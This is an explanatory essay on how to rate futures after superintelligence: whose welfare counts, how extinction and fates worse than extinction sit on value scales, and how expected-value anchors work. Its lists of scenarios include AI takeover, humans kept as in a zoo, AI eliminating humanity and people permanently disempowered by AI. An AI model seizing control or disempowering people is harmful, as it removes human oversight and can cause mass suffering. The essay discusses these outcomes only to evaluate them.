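# Judging whether a future after superintelligence is good for humans, and whether badness has a limit

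## What is being rated, and for whom

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build it and may succeed. If they do, could people judge the result good for humans, and on what scale? Forecasting alone cannot answer this, because two people who expect the same future can rate it very differently. They may count different beings, mean different things by a good life, or put the bottom of the scale in different places.

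The two ends of the scale are commonly called utopia, an imagined society about as good as a society can be, and dystopia, an imagined society in which life goes badly for most of its members. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill observes that writers since Plato have designed scores of utopias that now look rather dystopian. He expects the same of any utopia that people design today.

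MacAskill also specifies that a rating covers the whole history of a society. Someone who thinks no good future can begin with a coup may therefore rate a happy society lower because a dictator founded it. A history can also be good overall even if it includes a bad century. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, distinguish a society in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some moment from a society in which they outnumber them across everybody who will ever live. A society that passes through a miserable age may still have a long and happy future ahead of it, which a rating of that age alone would leave out.

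### Good for whom

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasant experience, satisfied wishes, or partly of things like knowledge and friendship. Whichever view is right, anyone rating a future has to specify whose welfare they are rating.

On the narrowest reading, a good future is one that is good for the roughly eight billion people alive now. What happens after they have all died matters only as far as they care about it. A wider reading covers humanity and its descendants, including people whose existence depends on how events unfold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses both readings in his work on when to build superintelligence. He calls the standpoint that considers only existing people "person-affecting" and the one that considers all possible future generations "impersonal".

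The widest reading is good overall, which counts every being whose life can go well or badly. Including animals already makes a large difference to how one rates the present. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year. They think this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human welfare, in which case the world today may be no better overall than centuries ago. Someone who counts only humans would find that conclusion bizarre.

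It also includes digital minds, if there ever are any. A digital mind is a being that runs on a computer and has subjective experiences. It could be an AI system or a detailed simulation of a brain. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and a 65% probability that one will exist by 2100. Asked to suppose that the first one arrives by 2040, respondents expected the numbers to grow quickly. Their median estimates suggested that within five years digital minds could have as much combined capacity for welfare as a billion humans. They disagreed about whether these minds' lives would be good or bad on balance, though they leaned slightly towards good. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already find the subject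 important, which may have skewed the percentages. But even if the probability is much lower, most of the world's future welfare or misery could belong to beings that are not human.

The readings can lead to opposite recommendations. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a simple calculation to show how much risk the people alive now should be willing to run. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left to live on average. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everybody with probability *x*, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how many years superintelligence adds. If it extended the remaining lifespan only from 40 years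 to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

The example can be extended to three choices. Humanity can launch superintelligence today with a 50% risk of killing everyone, wait two centuries until the risk has fallen to 1%, or never build it. Launching today is best for the people alive now, because it gives them an expected 700 years, while the other two options give them 40. For humanity as a whole, waiting looks far better, provided that nothing else destroys it in the meantime, because launching today carries a 50% chance that no later generation will live. Bostrom notes that very long delays can in theory be best on the impersonal view if they lower the risk of extinction. In a final variation, any superintelligence would run the economy on digital minds, a thousand for every human, and most of these minds would lead wretched lives. Someone who rates futures by what is good overall would then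 prefer never to build it, even though humans would lose a great deal. Bostrom's model does not cover this last case, because he sets aside digital minds, along with other matters he calls arcane, and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

So "good for humans" could mean either of the first two readings, and a future that is good for humans in both senses can still be terrible overall.

### Ranking and measuring

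Ranking futures means putting them in order from best to worst, while measuring them also means deciding how much better one is than another. The difference is easy to overlook because a ranking is enough for choosing among futures that are certain to come about, but nobody has that certainty with superintelligence.

Suppose someone ranks a wonderful future above a middling one, and the middling one above an empty universe. She can't decide from that ranking alone whether to give up a guarantee of the middling future for a 60% chance of the wonderful one and a 40% chance of the empty one. She should keep the guarantee if the middling future is nearly as good as the wonderful one, but take the gamble if it is barely better than nothing. So she also needs to know how much better each future is than the next, and one way to measure this is by which gambles she thinks are worth taking. Moorhouse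 and MacAskill use this method. They count an excellent future as more than twice as good as some other future if an even chance of the excellent one or near-term extinction is better than the other future for certain.

A value function is a rule that gives each future a number in this way, with higher numbers for better futures. A future that scores a tenth as high as the best possible one might still be wonderful to live in, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some futures that score less than half as high as the best would be truly wonderful in absolute terms. A low score relative to the best possible future means that humanity missed a great deal, but it doesn't imply that anyone is suffering.

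Some moral views do not allow the value of a future to be measured. People who hold them may be able to rank futures without saying how much better one is than another, or they may find some pairs impossible to compare, such as a free but violent society and a safe but servile one. For people who reject numerical value, MacAskill suggests asking, more crudely, how likely any state that society might reach is to lead to a near-best outcome, and how unlikely it is to lead to an astronomically bad one. This gives some guidance, but no rate at which to trade one probability against the other.

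Value functions also differ in whether they are bounded. A value function is bounded below if there is a fixed number that no future can score under, however terrible it is. Otherwise it is unbounded below, and for any number, some possible future would score lower.

### Five example futures

The five futures described here differ in who is alive, who is in charge and who suffers.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia, about a hundred billion people are alive at any time, some twelve times today's population. They live on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system, and all of them are very happy. They are free to do almost anything that does not harm others, and they choose among many cultures and communities. People bargain instead of going to war, science advances without endangering the world, and Earth's wild places have recovered. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

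In comfortable dependence, humans are rich, healthy and content, and AI systems make every important decision. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a domestic version, in which people let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date, what work they do and how they vote. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the political version as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over where civilization is going, along with any realistic means of getting it back, possibly while it survives and prospers. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, since people who can still revise the arrangement have not lost control. People in comfortable dependence also feel fine, whereas the description of lost human agency in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes people who feel disempowered or whose minds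 weaken. They also have plenty, unlike the humans in the most extreme scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), who become irrelevant to a culture made mostly by machines and stop benefiting from it.

Extinction here means that no humans remain and nothing of moral value replaces them. The second condition excludes futures in which humans are gone but digital minds flourish or suffer. Sienicki and Sienicki use the word in its biological sense, the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, which would include those futures.

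Under permanent tyranny, billions of humans live under a regime that nobody can remove. Most of them have lives not worth living, meaning that the bad in those lives outweighs the good for the people who live them. Ordinary tyrannies end when the tyrant dies, the army defects or a neighbour invades, but here none of that ever happens, and later generations are born into the same conditions as the first.

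Mass digital suffering is a future in which vast numbers of conscious digital minds suffer severely, whether humans are extinct, oppressed or perfectly comfortable. It could happen without anyone intending it. The main worry in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) is a powerful AI system that pursues some unrelated goal and creates suffering minds because they are slightly useful, for example as workers or inside scientific simulations. The organisation, which works chiefly on preventing such outcomes, also warns that suffering could be used deliberately, with one side in a conflict threatening to create it to extort concessions from a more compassionate opponent. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star might support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, more than a thousand trillion for every human now alive.

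### Why the bottom is the hard part

Much of the early writing on superintelligence took for granted that extinction was the bottom of the scale, since nothing more can go wrong for anybody once nobody is left. According to Sotala and Gloor, the worst case was usually an AI that wiped out humanity through indifference, or one that left some humans alive but steered the future by values that people today would find worthless. Writers treated both futures as having zero value, the lowest value on their scale.

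Yet many people think that some futures are worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor begin their case with individual lives, where the idea of a fate worse than death is familiar. They cite a study in which most severely ill hospital patients regarded certain conditions as worse than dying, including incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed. They concede that these answers are judgments about the future rather than reports of experience. They add that some people in countries that permit voluntary euthanasia have chosen to die when they could have gone on living, and this evidence is harder to dismiss.

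To rate a civilization rather than a person, they use a deliberately crude sum. A mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and never existing as 0. If six billion people lead mostly unhappy lives and four billion lead mostly happy ones, the total is −2 billion, which is lower than the zero an empty world would score.

The step is less secure than it looks from the arithmetic. A patient who would rather die compares two courses of her own life. Someone who judges that a civilization would be better extinct adds up many lives, including, in this example, four billion that are going well for the people living them, and concludes that it would be better if none of those people existed. A person can accept the judgment about the patient and reject the one about the civilization. But rejecting it gets harder as the happy minority shrinks, and if nobody is happy, there is no one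 on whose behalf to object.

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, which Sotala and Gloor specify as vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since defined it as suffering that is large compared with the suffering we should expect in the future and can still influence. Both definitions concern only the amount of suffering, so knowing that a future contains that much isn't enough to rate the future as a whole. The organisation gives the example of a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals to which some event adds 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones. That event is an s-risk, but because there are ten billion happy individuals for every unhappy one, many people would still rate the future very highly. Others would say that no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for suffering on that scale.

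The scale also has no clear reference points below extinction. Extinction is a definite condition, a population of zero with no successor. Futures worse than that can have more victims, or more severe or longer torment, and no obvious point marks the worst. Matter and energy limit how many minds can suffer and for how long. Whether the score also has a limit depends on the value function, so two people who agree on every fact about a terrible future can still disagree about it.

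## The scales people use, from dystopia to utopia

Several groups have built scales for rating the futures that advanced AI might bring, and they disagree about where to place extinction. Survey researchers make it the worst answer available, while people who worry about fates worse than extinction put it in the middle and rank those fates below it.

### Extinction at the bottom

AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, surveys researchers in the field. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the full text of its question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. Respondents assume that such intelligence will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five answers for its overall impact: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth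 in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey with the same five answers. Respondents give each answer a probability instead of choosing one, and in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

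*Forecasting AI Progress* also assigns numbers to the answers, from 2 for extremely good through 0 for neutral to −2 for extremely bad. If these numbers measure value, extinction is exactly as bad as rapid growth in flourishing is good, but respondents could answer without accepting that. AI Impacts numbers the same answers from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst, clearly just as labels.

The question is also about AI's impact, meaning the difference from how things would have gone without it, so someone who expects humanity to destroy itself without advanced AI could call even a mediocre future good on balance. Because the question is limited to the impact on humanity, digital minds and animals count only as far as humans care about them. The lowest answer is "extremely bad", so a respondent who dreads permanent tyranny more than extinction has to rate both the same.

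AI Impacts had the opposite worry, that people might be choosing the worst answer for disasters milder than extinction. In 2022 it added two questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People gave these probabilities similar to those they gave the worst answer, and AI Impacts guesses that much of the probability on the worst answer does refer to disasters on that scale. But the new questions grouped extinction with disempowerment, so the responses don't show which of the two people had in mind.

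Bostrom's 2002 article *Existential Risks* has the same floor. It sorts dangers on a grid by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would fare. The rows are personal, local and global, and the columns are endurable and terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and they threaten to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. *Endgame Philosophy* criticises this bar as needlessly high, because mass suffering across the whole planet falls into a lesser category if humanity survives it. The criticism is fair for disasters that end, but weaker for permanent ones, which can count as existential risks because of the potential lost.

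Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) enlarged the grid. It added one row for harms that affect many generations and another for harms that affect almost all of them. It also replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which covers death and any permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, and added an "imperceptible" column at the mild end. It defines an existential risk as one that is at least crushing and affects all or almost all future generations. *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that an imperceptible harm is a kind of endurable harm, so the columns overlap.

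Bostrom added one more label, "hellish", in brackets after "crushing". He explains in a note that one could extend the grid this way to cover fates worse than death. Sotala and Gloor developed the idea in a smaller grid of their own, with a hellish column one step worse than terminal. Its entries are extended torture followed by death for a single person, and a "global hellscape" for everybody. They think Bostrom implied that extinction was still the worst outcome, since he placed nothing in his own hellish column. That seems doubtful, because he says in the same article that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

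Even with the extra column, the grid can't rate a whole future. Severity describes what happens to the victims, but a rating has to account for everyone else too. Bostrom also designed the grid for dangers, so it doesn't cover good outcomes.

### Extinction in the middle

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a numerical scale on which extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of what a well-informed forecaster thinks could happen. Roughly, if the forecaster drew ten thousand possible futures, with likelier ones drawn more often, a best feasible future would be the best of them. They call any future above 0.9 near-best, or a "eutopia", and any future above 0.5 "mostly-great".

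They attach no special importance to the 0.5 line. They set the numbers by asking which gambles are worth taking, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much value as going from 0.45 to 0.55. They have no names for futures between 0 and 0.5 or for anything below 0.

The top of this scale depends on a forecast. A future better than the 99.99th percentile would score above 1. If a well-informed forecaster gave humanity almost no chance of ever leaving the solar system, the best feasible future would be much smaller, and common-sense utopia would score much closer to it.

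In 2022, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares published a scale that sorts futures into seven bins. Both were then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They compare each future with what could be done with a "universe-shard", their name for the part of the universe that humanity could reach before meeting the limits of cosmic expansion or the defended borders of an advanced alien civilisation.

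| Bin | Which futures belong in it |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | Those that achieve at least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Those that lose more than 5%, but are at least as good as a universe-shard packed with computers running splendid, merely human civilisations, where people are better protected, lead more satisfying lives and suffer far less pointless misfortune |
| Pretty Good | Those that are worse than that, but at least as good as a universe-shard packed with computers running lives about as good and meaningful as a typical fairly happy person's in 2022 |
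| Conscious Meh | Those that are worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe-shard, and contain a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | Those in the same range of value that contain little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Those that are worse than an empty universe-shard but fall short of Strong Dystopia |
| Strong Dystopia | Those that are about as bad as physics allows |

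Soares used the bins to give his own probabilities for how the future will go, depending on who or what ends up shaping it.

The good bins are far more demanding than their names suggest. The benchmark for "Pretty Good" is a future in which fairly happy people fill the reachable universe, and everything between that and complete emptiness is some kind of "Meh". The two Meh bins are not strictly ranked by value, because they differ in how much consciousness a future contains. A future in which great joy and great misery cancel out is a Conscious Meh, and it is worth no more than an empty universe.

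Weak Dystopia is just as wide. It covers both one unhappy planet in an otherwise lifeless universe and, if physics allows something much worse, billions of galaxies full of torment. The bins come without a definition of value, so anyone who uses them has to decide whether a larger civilisation is a better one.

### Lists, with and without an order

Other writers describe possible futures without placing them on a scale. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*.

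In three of the scenarios, nobody ever builds superintelligence. Humanity destroys itself by other means, returns to a pre-technological life like the Amish's, or lives in a surveillance state that bans the research ("1984"). In a fourth, people build one superintelligence, the "gatekeeper", which interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another, and technological progress stalls forever.

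Two of the futures have "utopia" in their names. In the libertarian one, humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace because they respect one another's property. In the egalitarian one, humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds have abolished property and everyone has a guaranteed income.

The remaining six turn on the relation between humans and a powerful AI:

- A "benevolent dictator" runs society by strict rules, and most people approve.
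- A "protector god" makes people happy while hiding so well that they feel in control and many doubt it exists.
- An "enslaved god" is a superintelligence that humans confine and use for good or ill.
- A "zookeeper" keeps some humans around, and they feel like animals in a zoo.
- "Conquerors" get rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources.
- "Descendants" replace humans too, but gracefully, so that people regard them as worthy heirs.

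Some of these descriptions don't determine a rating. The enslaved god could bring about almost anything, depending on who controls it. Comfortable dependence resembles both the benevolent dictator and the protector god, which differ mainly in whether people know who is in charge. Someone who cares only about how content people are has little reason to prefer either, unlike someone who thinks a good life includes understanding one's own situation.

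*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, gives a shorter list. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls and AI disappoints, as nuclear power did. In "Futurama", AI brings a change as large as the Industrial Revolution but remains a tool, and it does humanity a lot of good overall. "AI-Dystopia" rests on similar technical assumptions, but AI extends surveillance, destroys jobs while enriching a tiny elite, and makes oppression easier because human subordinates can no longer refuse or subvert orders. In the other two worlds, AI systems improve themselves and need nothing from humans. They act like benevolent gods toward people in "Singularia" and cause human extinction in "Paperclipalypse".

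Aaronson and Barak note that some people might call a future Futurama while others might call the same future AI-Dystopia. They compare this with how people see the present, where some see billions lifted out of poverty and others see the remaining inequality and suffering. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg would fit, Aaronson replied that it could be Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither. Three of the five names therefore both describe a future and judge it, so two people who use different names may still expect the same future.

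*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does put its list in order. The author sorts futures by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone builds superintelligence, whether AI takes control of the planet's resources for good, and whether more than half of the humans alive would rather be alive than dead. The twelve resulting groups are then ranked by the author's own preference:

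1. Superintelligence follows society's values and also respects animals and any conscious AI.
2. Many people or groups control superintelligences of their own.
3. Humanity never builds superintelligence.
4. Superintelligence follows society's values, but only humans benefit, and factory farms may continue.
5. Superintelligence obeys whoever created it.
6. AI has goals of its own but does not take over.
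7. AI takes over and humans benefit anyway.
8. AI takes over and humans live on in worse conditions than today.
9. A catastrophe destroys much of civilisation.
10. Everyone dies.
11. AI creates a world of humans who would prefer to be dead.
12. AI deliberately maximises human suffering.

The author thinks some of these are extremely unlikely, especially the last. The thresholds are also rough. For example, "everyone dies" means that the population falls by more than 99.9% within a century, which could leave nearly eight million of today's eight billion people alive.

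### The five futures on each scale

Most placements in this table follow directly from the definitions. Where a placement depends on a moral assumption, the table gives the alternatives.

| Example future | Survey answer | Score from 0 to 1 | Bin | Bostrom's grid, with "hellish" | Endgame rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | Extremely good | 0.0001 if value grows with size, 0.8 if it soon levels off | Conscious Meh if value grows with size, otherwise Weak Utopia or better | No place, unless staying small counts as lost potential | 1 |
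| Comfortable dependence | Good if contentment is enough, extremely bad if losing control is like extinction | Above 0, but anywhere up to 1 | Conscious Meh or better | No place, unless it permanently wastes humanity's potential | 7 |
| Extinction | Extremely bad | 0 | Unconscious Meh | Crushing, all generations | 10 |
| Permanent tyranny | Extremely bad | Below 0 | Weak Dystopia | Hellish, all generations | 11, if an AI rules |
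| Mass digital suffering | Depends on what happens to humans | Below 0, possibly far below | Weak Dystopia, or Strong Dystopia at the limit | Hellish, if digital minds count | 4, 10 or 11, depending on what happens to humans |

Extinction falls under the survey's worst answer, "extremely bad", but it is the zero point for Moorhouse and MacAskill and an Unconscious Meh for Bensinger and Soares. These placements are compatible with complete agreement about what extinction involves, because the other two scales include worse outcomes and the survey doesn't. A survey answer of "extremely bad" therefore doesn't imply that nothing could be worse.

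Common-sense utopia moves even further. A survey respondent would readily call it extremely good, but it is tiny compared with a full universe-shard. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support a hundred trillion times as many minds, and Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies within humanity's possible reach. For someone who thinks that twice as many good lives are twice as good, no amount of happiness per person could plausibly make up for that gap. They would rate this future below Pretty Good, as Conscious Meh. They might even rate it Unconscious Meh, since the conscious experience of a hundred billion people, though vast by today's standards, is almost nothing by the standards of a universe-shard.

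The scores of 0.0001 and 0.8 come from a table in which Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how different moral views might rate this future. The 0.0001 stands for any tiny positive number and, if anything, is too high. If value grows in proportion to resources, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one twenty-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. The 0.8 applies to views on which value approaches an upper limit, so a hundred billion wonderful lives already achieve most of the possible value.

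Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity develops mature technology but permanently achieves only a small part of the value it could have. If a society's value grows with its size, common-sense utopia would seem to qualify if its people could never reverse their decision to stay around one star. Yet nobody in it has suffered anything near a crushing harm. The grid measures severity by what happens to people, so it is hard to apply to a loss that consists entirely of people who never come to exist.

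Mass digital suffering is the hardest outcome to place on the survey's scale and in the endgame ranking. If humans are comfortable while vast numbers of digital minds suffer, a survey respondent who takes "for humanity" literally could answer "extremely good". The same future seems to belong fourth in the endgame ranking, among the futures in which only humans benefit. It drops to tenth if humans are extinct and to eleventh if an AI keeps humans in misery too, although the digital minds may suffer just as much in all three cases.

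### A final state or a whole history

*Ranking the endgames of AI development* assumes that the future stays relatively stationary, which its author calls a "rather large assumption". Otherwise, a future would have no single condition to rate. The author admits that history suggests otherwise, since good and bad regimes have come and gone for thousands of years and change has sped up. But science may get close to its limits within a century or two, and a superintelligence in charge would probably have stable values and hold conditions steady.

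A reader objected that the ninth group, major catastrophe, is an event after which civilisation might recover or decline further. The author conceded that it fits badly, and explained that the groups are conditions that would dominate the next few centuries or the next millennium. Earth may remain habitable for about another billion years, so the ranking covers only the start of that period. Bostrom, who thinks in terms of billions of years and many galaxies, calls even a delay of several million years brief.

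Rating futures strictly by how they end would give every future the same rating as extinction, because as far as physicists can tell, the universe will eventually run out of usable energy and all life will stop. Bostrom avoids this problem by counting a future as a success if humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential by the time it reaches hard physical limits.

How a society reaches its final state can matter too. Tegmark's "conquerors" and "descendants" scenarios both end in a world run by AI systems with no humans in it, and the AI systems could be identical. The scenarios differ in whether humans were eliminated or willingly handed over control. Anyone who cares about that difference has to rate the whole history, as MacAskill does.

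Nobody can foresee a whole history, so a scale that ranks whole histories is a poor guide to what to aim for now. MacAskill's essay for Forethought instead proposes a way to judge a society partway through. He calls a society a "viatopia" if it is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. This means its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

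MacAskill offers viatopia as an alternative to two older approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, and he thinks their record is bad. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, deal with the most urgent problems one at a time. He sees much to like in this, but he thinks superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and protopians have no way to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. He compares a viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. His provisional list of what a society would need includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also need to keep many futures open and give people the means and the motivation to reflect on their values.

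Bostrom made a similar argument in 2013, comparing humanity to a rocket in midair. The rocket could burn just enough fuel to hover for a while, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. It would do better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom concluded that humanity should seek a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state.

Judging societies in this way can produce uncomfortable results. A society with a 55% chance of reaching the best feasible future and a 45% chance of going extinct has an expected value of 0.55, so it is a viatopia. A common-sense utopia that is perfectly safe and will never change is a viatopia if it scores 0.8, but it falls far short if value grows with size and it scores 0.0001. Most people would much rather live in the safe society, and on many views of what is good for humans they would be right. Whether a society is a viatopia depends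 on where it is heading, so a miserable century counts for very little if what follows is long and good enough.

Comfortable dependence is hard to place for another reason. It has the abundance and perhaps the safety on MacAskill's list, but the people in it no longer decide where their society goes. By the numerical definition, it is still a viatopia if the AI systems in charge are likely enough to steer towards a near-best future. Someone who thinks a future can't be near-best unless people choose it for themselves would score that outcome lower, and so reject comfortable dependence.

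## Where the zero and the unit come from

An expected value such as 0.55 means something only if the scores behind it measure how much better one future is than another. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such scores from a person's choices between gambles. Her choices have to meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two prospects, a prospect being a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Either she finds one better or she finds them equally good (completeness).
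- If she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C (transitivity).
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is (independence).
- If she ranks A above B and B above C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain (continuity).

If she meets all four conditions, some value function describes her preferences, and she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected value. These conditions are demanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who use the method, call completeness "a very substantive assumption". Continuity is a bigger problem at the bottom of the scale. Someone violates it if she would refuse any chance of mass digital suffering, however small, no matter what she stood to gain. The method then can't assign a value to that future for her.

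Her choices don't determine the zero or the unit of her scores. She can add the same amount to every score, or multiply every score by the same positive number, without changing any of her choices. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units, so water freezes at 0 degrees on one scale and 32 on the other. Once she has given numbers to any two futures that she doesn't consider equally good, her choices determine all the other scores.

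### Scores above and below extinction

On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. To score any future between them, the rater finds the probability *p* at which she is indifferent between having that future for certain and taking a gamble with a chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the future also scores *p*. Someone who scores common-sense utopia at 0.8 would give it up for any gamble with more than an 80% chance of the best feasible future, while someone who scores it at 0.0001 would accept any chance above one in ten thousand.

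For a future worse than extinction, extinction becomes the certain option. The rater looks for the probability *q* at which she is indifferent between extinction and a gamble that gives the bad future with probability *q* and the best feasible future otherwise. Extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1, so if the bad future scores *v*, indifference means that *qv* + (1 − *q*) = 0, which gives *v* = −(1 − *q*)/*q*.

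| Chance of the bad future at which the gamble equals extinction | Score of the bad future |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.01 | −99 |
| 0.0001 | −9,999 |

The smaller the risk she will accept, the lower the score. Continuity guarantees that *q* is above zero, so every future gets a finite score. But *q* can be as close to zero as she likes, so the method itself sets no lower limit on the score.

Very negative scores are also very sensitive to her answer. If she says one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, the score falls from −999 to −9,999. Few people have a feel for that difference, particularly when the good outcome is a best feasible future that nobody can picture. A rater can check her answers by replacing that future with a more familiar one. If she scores a bad future at −99 and common-sense utopia at 0.8, she should be indifferent between extinction and a gamble with about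 a 0.8% chance of the bad future and common-sense utopia otherwise. If that gamble seems far too reckless or far too cautious, at least one of her earlier answers was wrong.

### What moves when the anchors move

Suppose a rater scores extinction at 0, the best feasible future at 1, and the worst at −10,000, a figure Moorhouse and MacAskill use to illustrate one kind of moral view. If she rescales so that the worst feasible future is 0 and the best is still 1, extinction moves to 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, and everything from extinction to the best feasible future falls in the top ten-thousandth of the scale. If she had scored the worst future at −1, extinction would have moved to 0.5.

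The table shows one imaginary rater's scores under three choices of anchor. She gives comfortable dependence 0.3, permanent tyranny −1 and mass digital suffering −99, and she thinks a long continuation of today's world would be worth 0.1.

| Example future | Extinction = 0, best = 1 | Today's world = 0, best = 1 | Worst = 0, best = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.99998 |
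| Comfortable dependence | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.99993 |
| Extinction | 0 | −0.11 | 0.99990 |
| Permanent tyranny | −1 | −1.22 | 0.99980 |
| Mass digital suffering | −99 | −110.1 | 0.99000 |

All three columns describe the same preferences. In each, extinction is exactly halfway between permanent tyranny and the best feasible future, so she is indifferent between extinction and a coin toss between the other two. But if the last column were rounded to one decimal place, every future in it would score 1.0, and a reader who saw only those figures would think she considered all five equally excellent.

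The ratio between two improvements in value stays the same when the anchors of the scale change, but the ratio between two levels of value depends on where zero is. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction or something equally worthless this century, and that if it does, the future will be a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Removing the risk entirely would raise the expected score from 0.08 to 0.1. Making the surviving future as good as it could be would raise it from 0.08 to 0.8, a gain 36 times as large. If extinction scored 0.5 instead of 0 and the best feasible future still scored 1, the mediocre future would score 0.55, which is more than half the best score instead of a tenth of it. The two gains would be 0.01 and 0.36, so the second would still be 36 times the first.

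The unit matters in a similar way. It is usually the distance from extinction to the best feasible future, but a rater could instead use the distance from extinction to a common-sense utopia. The best feasible future would then score 1.25 for the person who had given common-sense utopia 0.8, and 10,000 for the person who had given it 0.0001. This makes it easier to see that they disagree about how much better an unfamiliar good future could be than a familiar one.

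Moorhouse and MacAskill want their top anchor to stay fixed. If each reader's own forecast defined the best feasible future, the anchor would shift whenever the reader learned something. And if a reform improved every possible future, it would improve the best one too, so it might not raise anyone's score. They compare this to a receding oasis. To avoid it, they rely on their well-informed forecaster, who knows far more than anyone does today, though not enough to predict chaotic events. This keeps the anchor fixed, but nobody alive can say exactly where it is.

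### Candidates for zero

Human extinction might not leave the universe empty, because wild animals may live on and there may be life elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on leading cosmological theories the universe is far larger than the part we can observe. If that is right, they think it very likely that it contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Someone who assigns zero to an empty universe would therefore have to work out how well the aliens are doing before scoring human extinction. If she assigns zero to extinction instead, she can ignore the aliens, at least if she simply adds up value from place to place, because whatever happens far away happens in every future she compares.

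Today's world is the most natural zero in conversation, since "good" then means better than now. But a rating covers a whole history, not a moment, so to chart today's world beside common-sense utopia, MacAskill imagines a future that keeps the most relevant features of the present for as long as common-sense utopia would last. He counts only human lives. Leaving animals out matters a great deal because, if the misery of farmed animals outweighs everything good in the present, a continuation of today's world is worse than extinction, and a future could score above zero while still being worse than no future at all. This zero also depends on when the rating is made, since a future that falls short of 2026 might have looked like progress in 1926.

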